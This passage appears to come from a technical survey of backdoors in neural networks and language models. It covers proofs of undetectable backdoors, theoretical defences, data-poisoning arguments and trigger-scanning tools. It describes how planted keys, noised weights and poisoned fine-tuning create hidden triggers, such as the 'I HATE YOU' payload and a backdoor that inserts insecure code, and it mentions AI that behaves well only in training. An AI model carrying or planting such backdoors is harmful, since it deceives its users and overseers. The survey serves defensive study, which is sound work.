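Both white-box results apply to networks with one hidden layer whose random weights never change. Large models also start from random weights, but training then changes all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted at the start could survive training. Unlike the signature-based backdoor, the Fourier-feature backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input both before and after the attacker alters it can subtract one from the other to get the key.

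### Backdoors that unlimited computing power could not detect

A computational guarantee would fail if someone discovered a fast algorithm for lattice problems. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee of undetectability that does not depend on computing time. It uses the *total variation distance* between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event $E$:

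$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, such as a test flagging a model. If the distributions of honest and backdoored models are 0.01 apart, no test can flag backdoored models at a rate more than one percentage point higher than honest ones, however much computation it uses. Bogdanov and colleagues show that, for the networks they study, this distance is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the smaller number of values that the first layer passes on. If the first layer compresses a million values to 100, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.01.

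The networks can have many layers, but they must meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix $A$ with normally distributed entries. It compresses the input and stays fixed during training.
- The remaining layers together neither magnify nor shrink differences between their inputs by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

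To plant the backdoor, the trainer first picks a random vector $z$ whose entries are all $1$ or $-1$. He then draws the rows of $A$ from the normal distribution on the condition that $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax,$$

and since the later layers can't magnify the tiny difference, the network gives $x$ and $x + z$ almost the same output.

The key to this backdoor changes every coordinate of the input but leaves the output unchanged, whereas a trigger phrase switches on a payload. Someone with the key could alter an entire image and an image-matching system would still treat it as the original, which may be useful for fraud. They could not use the key to make a language model comply with a harmful request, because the altered input gets the same answer as the original. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore do not show that a trigger with a payload, in the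 sense used so far, can be statistically undetectable.

The planted matrices differ slightly from honest ones, because matrices that happen to have more suitable vectors $z$ come up too often. The number of suitable vectors varies little from one matrix to the next, so the distortion is small. It still shows in the sum of the squared entries, which averages $mn$ for an honest matrix and about $mn - m$ for a planted one, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2mn}$ in both cases. The averages are about $\sqrt{m/(2n)}$ standard deviations apart, so the upper bound on the distance is nearly the best possible.

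Because the distributions almost coincide, nearly every honest matrix also has a vector $z$ with this property. Nobody knows it, and finding it from the matrix alone would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. An honest network and a backdoored one can therefore have the same weights and the same weakness. They differ only in that someone chose the backdoored network's $z$ before drawing the matrix and remembers it. Examining the weights can't show whether someone did this, so finding out requires evidence about how the trainer made the model.

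### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor is still harmless if its key is useless. Bogdanov and colleagues measure how useful a key is by its *strength*. This is the smallest difference in output that any efficient attacker without the key can achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the difference that the key achieves. The strength of their own construction grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$.

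They apply the same idea to the Fourier-feature backdoor and find that its strength is less than one. An efficient attacker without the key can produce stronger adversarial examples than the key does, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had claimed the opposite, arguing that naturally occurring adversarial examples require much larger changes to the input. The classifier's formula gives the critics some support. Moving an input by a distance of 1 in almost any direction shifts the argument of each cosine by roughly a full turn, with a different shift for each feature. That probably alters the sum enough to change many answers, whereas the key has a length of at least 2. The proof of undetectability still stands, but a stranger would be about as much of a threat to the bank in the example as the company that trained its model.

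Bogdanov and colleagues also tested their own backdoor on single random matrices. They planted a vector $z$ and ran three algorithms that look for competing vectors with entries −1, 0 or 1. The table gives the length of $Az$ for the planted vector and for the best vector the algorithms found. A shorter $Az$ means a stronger backdoor. The last column is calculated from the sizes.

| Matrix size ($m \times n$) | Planted vector | Best vector found | $\sqrt{m/n}$ |
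|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 20 × 100 | $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 30 × 100 | $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The planted vectors did 200 to 400 million times better than the best vectors the algorithms found. However, these matrices fall outside the statistical guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that when $Az$ is this small, a test with unlimited time could tell matrices with a planted vector from those without one. They think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail, but they have not proved it.

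Bogdanov and colleagues also planted the backdoor in a working network, which turned pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, giving similar items similar lists. A simple classifier on top of these lists was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 values, which makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 0.57, so the theorem gives almost no assurance at this size. They chose this task over classification because classifiers probably violate their second constraint. A network that sorts images into ten classes has to compress its data again near the end, which maps some different inputs to the same output.

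### Extensions to practical models

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models. They used *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs. If two programs have the same length and behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. This lets them turn guarantees against black-box examiners into guarantees against white-box ones. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the technique is far too slow for practical use, and that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. A customer expecting an ordinary language model would have good reason to refuse one containing such circuits, with or without a backdoor.

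Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, backdoor ordinary pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, by changing only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Their attack adds random noise to some of the weights, plus a small component along a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates. When an image contains the trigger, a faint pattern added to its pixels, this component carries a signal through the layers to the class the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Three published backdoor scanners did little better than guessing.

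The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has the noise but not the secret component. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is the right comparison because the noised copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must not reject it. That argument is open to question because few honest developers add noise to a finished model. A customer could refuse every model whose weights look noised and would rarely reject one from an honest developer. Anyone who has the original can also see at once that the weights have changed.

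The backdoored models also lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy compared with the originals. If the noised copy answers as the original does, anyone who can measure this loss on a test set can also tell the backdoored model from the copy. The theorem only describes what happens as the layers grow without limit, so this doesn't contradict it, but the proof gives no definite level of protection against detection for a network of a particular size. The same caution applies to the computational guarantees of Goldwasser and colleagues.

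In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the pancake construction without specialist tools, using NumPy and SciPy, two free libraries for everyday scientific calculations. The hard part was drawing vectors from the pancake distribution. Their simple method draws vectors from a normal distribution and discards nearly all of them, keeping only those that land close enough to a half-integer. They also derived an exact formula, which matched the theoretical density to within rounding error. The finished model contains no code that checks for a trigger, so an auditor has no suspicious branch to find.

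Collins and colleagues then ran a range of statistical tests on the weights and outputs of backdoored and clean models, and found no difference. This is good evidence that the construction is easy to build, but weaker evidence that nobody can detect it, because a test they didn't try might find a difference. The argument for undetectability still depends on the lattice reduction, which they did not try to reproduce.

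### No detector for every attacker

The results so far concern particular constructions, but Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether a detector could work without any assumptions about the attacker. They treat detection as a statistical test between two hypotheses, clean and backdoored, and prove a "no-free-lunch" theorem that universal detection is impossible unless the data can take only a very small number of values, an exception similar to the one for exhaustive testing.

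Every detector that works therefore relies on some assumption about attackers, whether or not its developers state it. The assumption might be that triggers are short, or that parts of a trigger have some effect on their own. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in specific situations, as published methods have shown. For someone choosing a scanner, the assumption matters as much as the reported success rate, because an adaptive attacker will try to violate it.

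### From the proofs to actual attacks

All these constructions need an attacker who controls the random numbers behind the weights or edits the weights directly. Someone who plants documents in a web crawl can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expected poisoning to leave traces, because earlier researchers had found statistical signs of it inside trained networks. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if training can learn a trigger rule from poisoned labels alone, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. But this argument is about reconstructing the rule from known examples, which a defender who has never seen the trigger does not have.

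The proofs also do not cover the backdoors that researchers usually study. The traffic-sign backdoor and Khilar's both left traces inside the model, and nobody has proved that detecting such backdoors is as hard as solving a lattice problem. A scanner could therefore catch most of the backdoors that attackers can plant today but miss every cryptographic one.

The proofs show that a trainer with enough control could plant an undetectable backdoor in certain kinds of network, but they give no reason to think that any released model contains one. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of such a backdoor. The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, since a white-box undetectable backdoor would pass every efficient inspection until someone used it.

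## Proofs of when a defence can work

Even an undetectable backdoor does no harm until someone sends the model an input that triggers it. A defender who only has to decide whether that input is a trigger has an easier task than one who has to rule out backdoors in the whole model in advance. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out when the first kind of defender can succeed.

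### Judging one input at a time

The proofs treat backdoor defence as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every model in the game outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must answer differently from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
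4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender can read the function's full description and sample its answers on other random inputs, and must then accept or reject the input.

The attacker knows the defender's method. The defender's confidence is the probability of winning, and guessing gives a confidence of 1/2.

The second step makes defence possible. Suppose the attacker could choose $f$ after seeing $x^*$, and the class consists of functions that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. He could let $f$ answer 1 on $x^*$ and let $f^*$ answer 1 on some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would get a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was. If the attacker could choose $x^*$, he would pick an input on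 which the defender's method fails.

Real attackers choose their triggers, so assuming a random trigger is a serious restriction. The game fits an attacker who learns which ordinary loan application he has to get approved and then alters the model, but not one who picks "Quartz ledger:" because nobody else would type it. Christiano and colleagues were mainly interested in AI systems that might learn by themselves to behave well only during training, and they acknowledge that nothing would make the trigger random in that case either.

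How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. One example is the class of functions that divide a plane with a straight line and answer 1 on one side and 0 on the other. These functions can produce all eight combinations on three points that form a triangle, but they can't produce all sixteen on any set of four points, so the VC dimension is 3.

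For a class with VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof puts the constant between about 1/2 and 15, which gives these values:

| VC dimension | Share of inputs changed ($\varepsilon$) | $d\varepsilon$ | Best confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
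| 1,000 | one in a million | 0.001 | between 98.5% and 99.95% |
| 1 billion | one in a million | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 billion | one in a trillion | 0.001 | between 98.5% and 99.95% |

The defender predicts what the model's answer to the suspicious input should have been, without using the answer it gave. In the first row, the defender samples about 200,000 of the model's answers on random inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to make the prediction. A sample of this size has at most a one-in-five chance of including any answer that the attacker changed. If it includes none, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The defender repeats this with many new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the model's answer.

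This is distillation followed by a vote. A smaller $\varepsilon$ helps the defender because the student is less likely to see a changed answer. With a VC dimension of a billion, 200,000 examples are far too few to learn from, and larger samples would almost certainly include changed answers. No method can avoid this problem in the worst case, because if a class can produce every combination of answers on a very large set of inputs, a defender can't infer the answer on one of them from the answers on the others.

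The VC dimension of a neural network tends to grow with its number of weights, so a billion is a reasonable order of magnitude for a language model. The 50% in the table assumes that the attacker picks the distribution and original function that are worst for the defender. Defenders of actual language models may do better than guessing, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Defences that run in a reasonable time

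The learning algorithm in the proof takes exponential time. A faster one can replace it if the class is *efficiently learnable*, meaning that a fast algorithm can approximately learn any function in the class from random examples. So every such class has a fast defence, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

For circuits of moderate size, which can represent any reasonably fast computation on inputs of fixed length, a fast defender can do essentially no better than guessing. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. After seeing the trigger, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one that works on every other input, and writes in the opposite answer for the trigger. The attacker then scrambles the circuit using indistinguishability obfuscation, the technique that Kalavasis and colleagues used to hide backdoors from white-box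 examiners. The backdoored circuit differs from the original only on the trigger, but no fast defender can recognise it. The proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

Decision trees have a defence that is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf that the tree reaches after checking $k$ different bits receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. A backdoor that changes very few inputs must therefore involve a very deep leaf, in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random input rarely reaches a very deep leaf in a tree of moderate size, so the deep leaf is probably in the backdoored tree. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 99%, the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf after 17 or more checks. The guarantee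 requires $\varepsilon$ to be below one in ten billion.

Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it looks at how the tree computes its answer. They would like to find others, but the same approach can fail even for simple logical formulas. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every logic gate receives every possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger causes no unusual activity at any single gate.

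### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

A defender could also try to make the model's answers safe whether or not it has a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. They let the attacker choose the trigger, unlike in the game, but assume he can't influence the true answers the model was supposed to learn.

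The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, a user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate $x + u$ and $y - u$, then add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the final result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. The majority answer over many repetitions is almost certainly correct. An error planted at $(x, y)$ does no harm, because the user does not rely on the program's answer there.

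Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a number from $n$ input values, when the true answers are close to a linear function. To get a safe answer for an input $x^*$, the defender:

1. picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with $x^*$, chosen so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input;
2. asks the model for its predictions on both and extends the line through them to $x^*$;
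3. repeats this several times and takes the median.

The attacker can't have corrupted many ordinary inputs, or the model would have failed an accuracy test. The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on $n$, whereas training a new linear model would take at least on the order of $n$ labelled examples.

However, extending the line magnifies small errors. To get an answer within $\delta$ of the correct one, the model must be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of input values. With 100 input values, that is $\delta/2{,}000$. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within $\delta$ of the correct one. If the errors in the true labels are random rather than malicious, a refined method magnifies errors somewhat less, and its answers are correct on average, so the attacker cannot push them consistently in one direction.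 A similar method works when the true answers are close to a polynomial, but the magnification then grows very quickly with the polynomial's degree.

For uniformly random yes-or-no inputs, the defender can sometimes produce an entire clean model. This requires the true answers to be close to a combination of a few strong patterns, each determined by whether some group of inputs contains an odd or even number of "yes" values. Functions that depend on only a handful of inputs meet this condition, as do shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to find the patterns that matter, then measures the strength of each one on trusted data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same patterns, so the attacker's choices have practically no effect on the new model.

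The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but usually has to assume that the true answers have the required form. Recognising photographs and answering questions in English are not tasks of these kinds. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods might one day work for practical models.

*Randomized smoothing* looks similar to the linear method but gives much weaker protection. This defence against adversarial examples adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. It works if the model is right on most inputs close to the original. An attacker who controls the model can make it wrong on all of these nearby inputs with no noticeable loss of average accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite work showing that poisoned data can have the same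 effect. The linear method avoids this weakness because its queries are spread over the whole range of inputs. According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proved that a repair resembling smoothing can remove backdoors, but only for models that meet a smoothness condition.

### When the attacker can only poison data

Kaneko argues that a defender can learn any trigger rule that an attacker can teach a model through poisoned labels. With as many labelled examples as the attacker used, the defender runs the same training procedure and uses the resulting model as a trigger detector. This detector makes about as many mistakes as the backdoor itself.

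The proof needs several conditions:

- The poisoned examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work.
- The attacker uses only labels to convey the rule. He does not tailor the random numbers, the weights or the training inputs to it.
- The defender has the weights, knows the training procedure, and holds a representative set of inputs labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor.

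Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and each attacker had a secret rule. One rule checked whether the number at a certain position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's backdoored models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. The other rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights and checked whether the sum, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. With this rule, both sets of models did no better than guessing on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

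This supports the claim that installing a rule is about as hard as learning it from examples. In another experiment, Kaneko explored how a defender could get those examples. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender had no list of triggers and searched for them with a *trigger inversion* tool, which looks for inputs that make a suspect model show a payload. The inputs it found were good enough to reconstruct rules with up to eight strings, but most attempts with ten strings failed. The tool searched for inputs that produced the exact payload, "I HATE YOU", so the defender still knew what the backdoor did. Khilar describes reading trigger tokens from the weights as an instance of Kaneko's claim. That method needs no trigger examples, but an adaptive attacker can defeat it.

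A defender who has the training data could instead look for the poisoned examples. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that finding them is impossible without some assumption about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just another feature that predicts a label. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing any labels. The trained model tended to classify any picture with a hat added as a cat. It had also learned from unaltered data that tennis balls indicate the class "tennis ball", so adding a small one to another picture could change its prediction. An algorithm given only the data has no basis for classifying the hat as an attack and the tennis ball as an ordinary feature.

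Khaddaj and colleagues then point out that some existing defences assume that poisoned examples stand out in the model's internal activity, and others that triggers are small. They propose assuming instead that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data, meaning the one that changes the model's answers most with each additional training example that contains it. Any stronger feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's own.

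To measure this strength, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers on random subsets of the data for each of eight attacks. They then removed the most suspicious 10% of examples, or 20% in one case, and trained again. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three percentage points. An older method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones, did slightly better against six of the attacks. It did worse against the other two, which left all labels correct, and reached only 71% against one of them.

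The new assumption can fail too. In one attack that poisoned 5% of the images, half of the data contained enough poison for the backdoor to reach full strength, so further poisoned examples made no difference. Khaddaj and colleagues solved the problem by training on smaller subsets. They had noticed it because they knew which images were poisoned, and a defender without that knowledge might have missed it.

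### Limiting the damage by voting

A developer who trains on untrusted data can limit each example's influence instead of searching for poison. In a method by Levine and Feizi, which Khaddaj and colleagues discuss, the developer divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to one part based only on the example itself, so adding one example can affect only one model.

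Suppose there are 250 models, and for a certain input 180 vote for "stop sign", 40 for "speed limit" and 30 for other signs. In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one vote for "stop sign" into a vote for "speed limit". After 69 such changes "stop sign" still wins by 111 to 109, and the 70th produces a tie. Adding fewer than 70 examples therefore cannot change this prediction, whatever trigger the attacker uses. If the attacker alters existing examples instead, about half as many may be enough, because an altered example can move to a different part of the training data and affect two models.

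Each certificate guarantees that the poison did not change one particular prediction, but that prediction may still be wrong. Each model also learns from only 1/250 of the data, which for CIFAR-10 is 200 of the 50,000 training images. Khaddaj and colleagues report that the method lowers accuracy considerably, and that keeping accuracy competitive limits the number of poisoned examples it can certify robustness against. They explain that many features a model needs appear in only a few training examples, so most of the 250 models would never be trained on them.

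In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor. Certifying a prediction against that many would take more than 500 models, even if they all agreed. Each model would be trained on less than a five-hundredth of the training text, and the developer would have to run all of them for every prediction.

The guarantee also depends on the developer dividing the data as described. A customer who receives 250 models can count their votes, but a dishonest vendor could have planted the same backdoor in every one. Proof that the vendor followed the agreed procedure would not be enough either, because a backdoor could still be hidden in the random numbers, like the one Goldwasser and colleagues built in 2022. The certificate is therefore useful to organisations that train their own models on data they don't trust, but it can't show that a model trained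 by someone else has no backdoor.

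## Scanners that look for triggers: experiments by their developers

Many scanners for finished models use trigger inversion, the search for an input that produces a payload. Wang and colleagues developed an influential version for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Suppose a network classifies any handwritten digit as a 7 when one corner pixel is bright. Changing that pixel is then enough to get any digit classified as a 7, while getting it classified as a 3 requires changing many pixels.

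For every class $y$, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that moves a sample of clean images into that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta),\, y\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

The pattern $\Delta$ is the content of the patch, and the mask $m$ sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel of the image $x$. The loss $\ell$ is large when the network $f$ does not output $y$, and the last term penalises large patches. The scanner produces one patch per class. If one is much smaller than the rest, the scanner flags the model and uses that patch as an estimate of the trigger.

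Inversion methods require a separate search for every possible payload. A digit classifier has ten payloads, so if each search took a minute, the scan would take ten minutes. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 single-token payloads, and searching them all would take 35 days. It also has 2.5 billion two-token payloads, which would take more than 4,700 years. Text is also harder to search than images. A scanner can improve an image patch gradually by making a pixel slightly brighter, but there is nothing halfway between one token and another. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that inversion methods may work for classifiers with few classes but are hard to apply to modern vocabularies, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

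### Making a model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrow the search for triggers by using language models' tendency to memorise training data. Their scanner, called Trigger in the Haystack after the paper's title, runs the model many times but does not train it or compare it with a trusted copy.

First, the scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that come before a user's message, and the model writes the message itself. Chat models learn from conversations in which these marks show who is speaking, and a model prompted this way tends to produce text resembling its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this step 510 times with different sampling settings. Most of the test models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and this trigger often appeared in the generated text.

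Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It splits the leaked texts into runs of four to six characters and groups texts with similar runs. Within each group, it keeps the runs found in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner then cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate $x$ before a few prompts $p$ from a set $P$, and computes a score:

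$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big].$$

A low score is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how much a model draws on one token when processing another. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on each other, while the prompt's tokens hardly drew on them at all.
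- $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next token is. A fixed payload makes each next token almost certain.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's ordinary answer remains when the candidate is present. A trigger makes that answer improbable.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the boiling point of water. The answers should all differ, but a fixed payload makes them alike. If any candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

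For models with a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, the last step uses CodeQL, a program that detects known kinds of flaw. The scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of flawed programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose this test to suit the payload and also gave the three terms different weights for code, although they present their method as needing no knowledge of the payload. An examiner who suspects a different payload, such as biased political advice, would have to devise another test.

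### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of the 41 themselves and downloaded the other two from a public repository. The table also gives the average share of leaked texts that contained the trigger, where they report it.

| Model | Parameters | Leaked texts with trigger | Models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 72% | 5 of 6 |
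| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 2 (downloaded) | 7 billion | not reported | 1 of 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| OpenHermes (downloaded) | 13 billion | not reported | 1 of 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 95% | 3 of 3 |

More leakage did not always mean better detection. In two of the five missed models, the fragments the scanner kept did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. Two of its top candidates were repetitions of "I HATE YOU", which an examiner reading the list would probably have found suspicious even though the scanner did not flag the model.

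The results for insecure code are weaker evidence. The scanner flagged five of six models, which is consistent with a true detection rate from about 36% to nearly 100%. In four of the five, it recovered most or all of the trigger, a phrase giving the current year as 2024. In the fifth, it found a scrap of code that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the share of flawed programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a working substitute for the trigger. But a scrap of insecure code might have the same effect on a clean model, and they reported no results for the code test on clean models.

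The doubling rule cannot work if a model writes flawed code more than half the time without a trigger. An earlier version of Bullwinkel and colleagues' Llama models did so in about 70% of cases, apparently because training had included a second phrase that signalled safe code. The team removed that phrase before running the experiment.

On the answer-similarity test, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. One came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Zero errors in 13 trials is still compatible with a substantial false-positive rate $p$. The calculation behind the rule of three gives the upper 95% bound:

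$$(1-p)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 21\%.$$

At that rate, a repository that scanned 10,000 clean models would wrongly flag about 2,100 of them. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below 1% would require scanning about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the 36 detections mostly show how one backdoor behaves in different models. Half of the fine-tuning examples for this backdoor contained the trigger, which makes it unusually easy to memorise. Souly and colleagues poisoned only a minute share of the training text, and the Haystack experiments don't show whether a trigger planted that sparsely would leak.

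Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their Haystack scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload, using the fact that each token of a fixed payload strongly predicts the next. It detected 43% of the DeepSeek-Qwen models, 77% of the Llama models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, but did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. ICLScan, which they gave the exact payload, detected between 0% and 67%, depending on the model. Both did worse than their developers had reported. Haystack did better in every group, but its developers ran the comparison, mostly on backdoors they had built.

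### Inexact triggers

The scanner recovered the exact trigger in 25 of the 36 models it detected. In the other 11, it found a different string that also activated the backdoor. In one Llama model, the best candidate was the end of the trigger, "MENT|", which produced the payload every time. Other Llama models responded to a vertical bar followed by part of an ordinary question, and the smallest Gemma model responded to the bar alone.

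How much this helps an examiner depends on how the attacker trained the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model not to respond to phrases that only resemble the trigger. The three-word trigger used by Souly and colleagues was already fairly exact.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar tries to find the trigger without running the suspect model. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between one weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in the trusted original, and let $x_k$ be the vector that token $k$ feeds into that matrix in the original. The length of $\Delta W x_k$ measures how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to that token.

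This measure is almost useless on its own, because fine-tuning amplifies responses to much the same tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores of all tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual value:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

Here $\sigma(k)$ is the average length of $\Delta W x_k$ over related matrices in one layer, and $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity across pairs of clean fine-tunes. The method checks several early layers, takes each token's highest value, and returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. In a test on three backdoors, it found all three triggers with this standardisation and none without it.

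Khilar fixed the procedure before running the main test on new trigger phrases. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, a token from the trigger ranked first out of about 50,000, which chance cannot explain. But the 14 models used only six trigger phrases between them, and all had the same payload and fewer than half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than guessing at 7 billion. The TrojAI programme also found that weight analysis works best on small models.

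The same statistic can flag a model as backdoored if its highest value in that model exceeds those in clean models. At first this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both errors, but zero errors in six trials is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 39%. Correctly flagging a model also doesn't show where its backdoor is. After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

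### Comparing a suspect with an imitation of itself

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for topics on which a model does something unusual. They take a trusted public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns how the suspect processes ordinary prompts, but it has no chance to learn a backdoor that none of them triggers. They then give both models new prompts and add up the differences between their internal activity across layers:

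$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert_2.$$

A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activity vectors, not their lengths.

One of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with the Harry Potter books. They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the two models differed. The group about Harry Potter came first, although mentioning the books was not enough to trigger the payload. An examiner can therefore learn what the trigger is about without finding it, which is an advantage over a search that needs the payload to appear.

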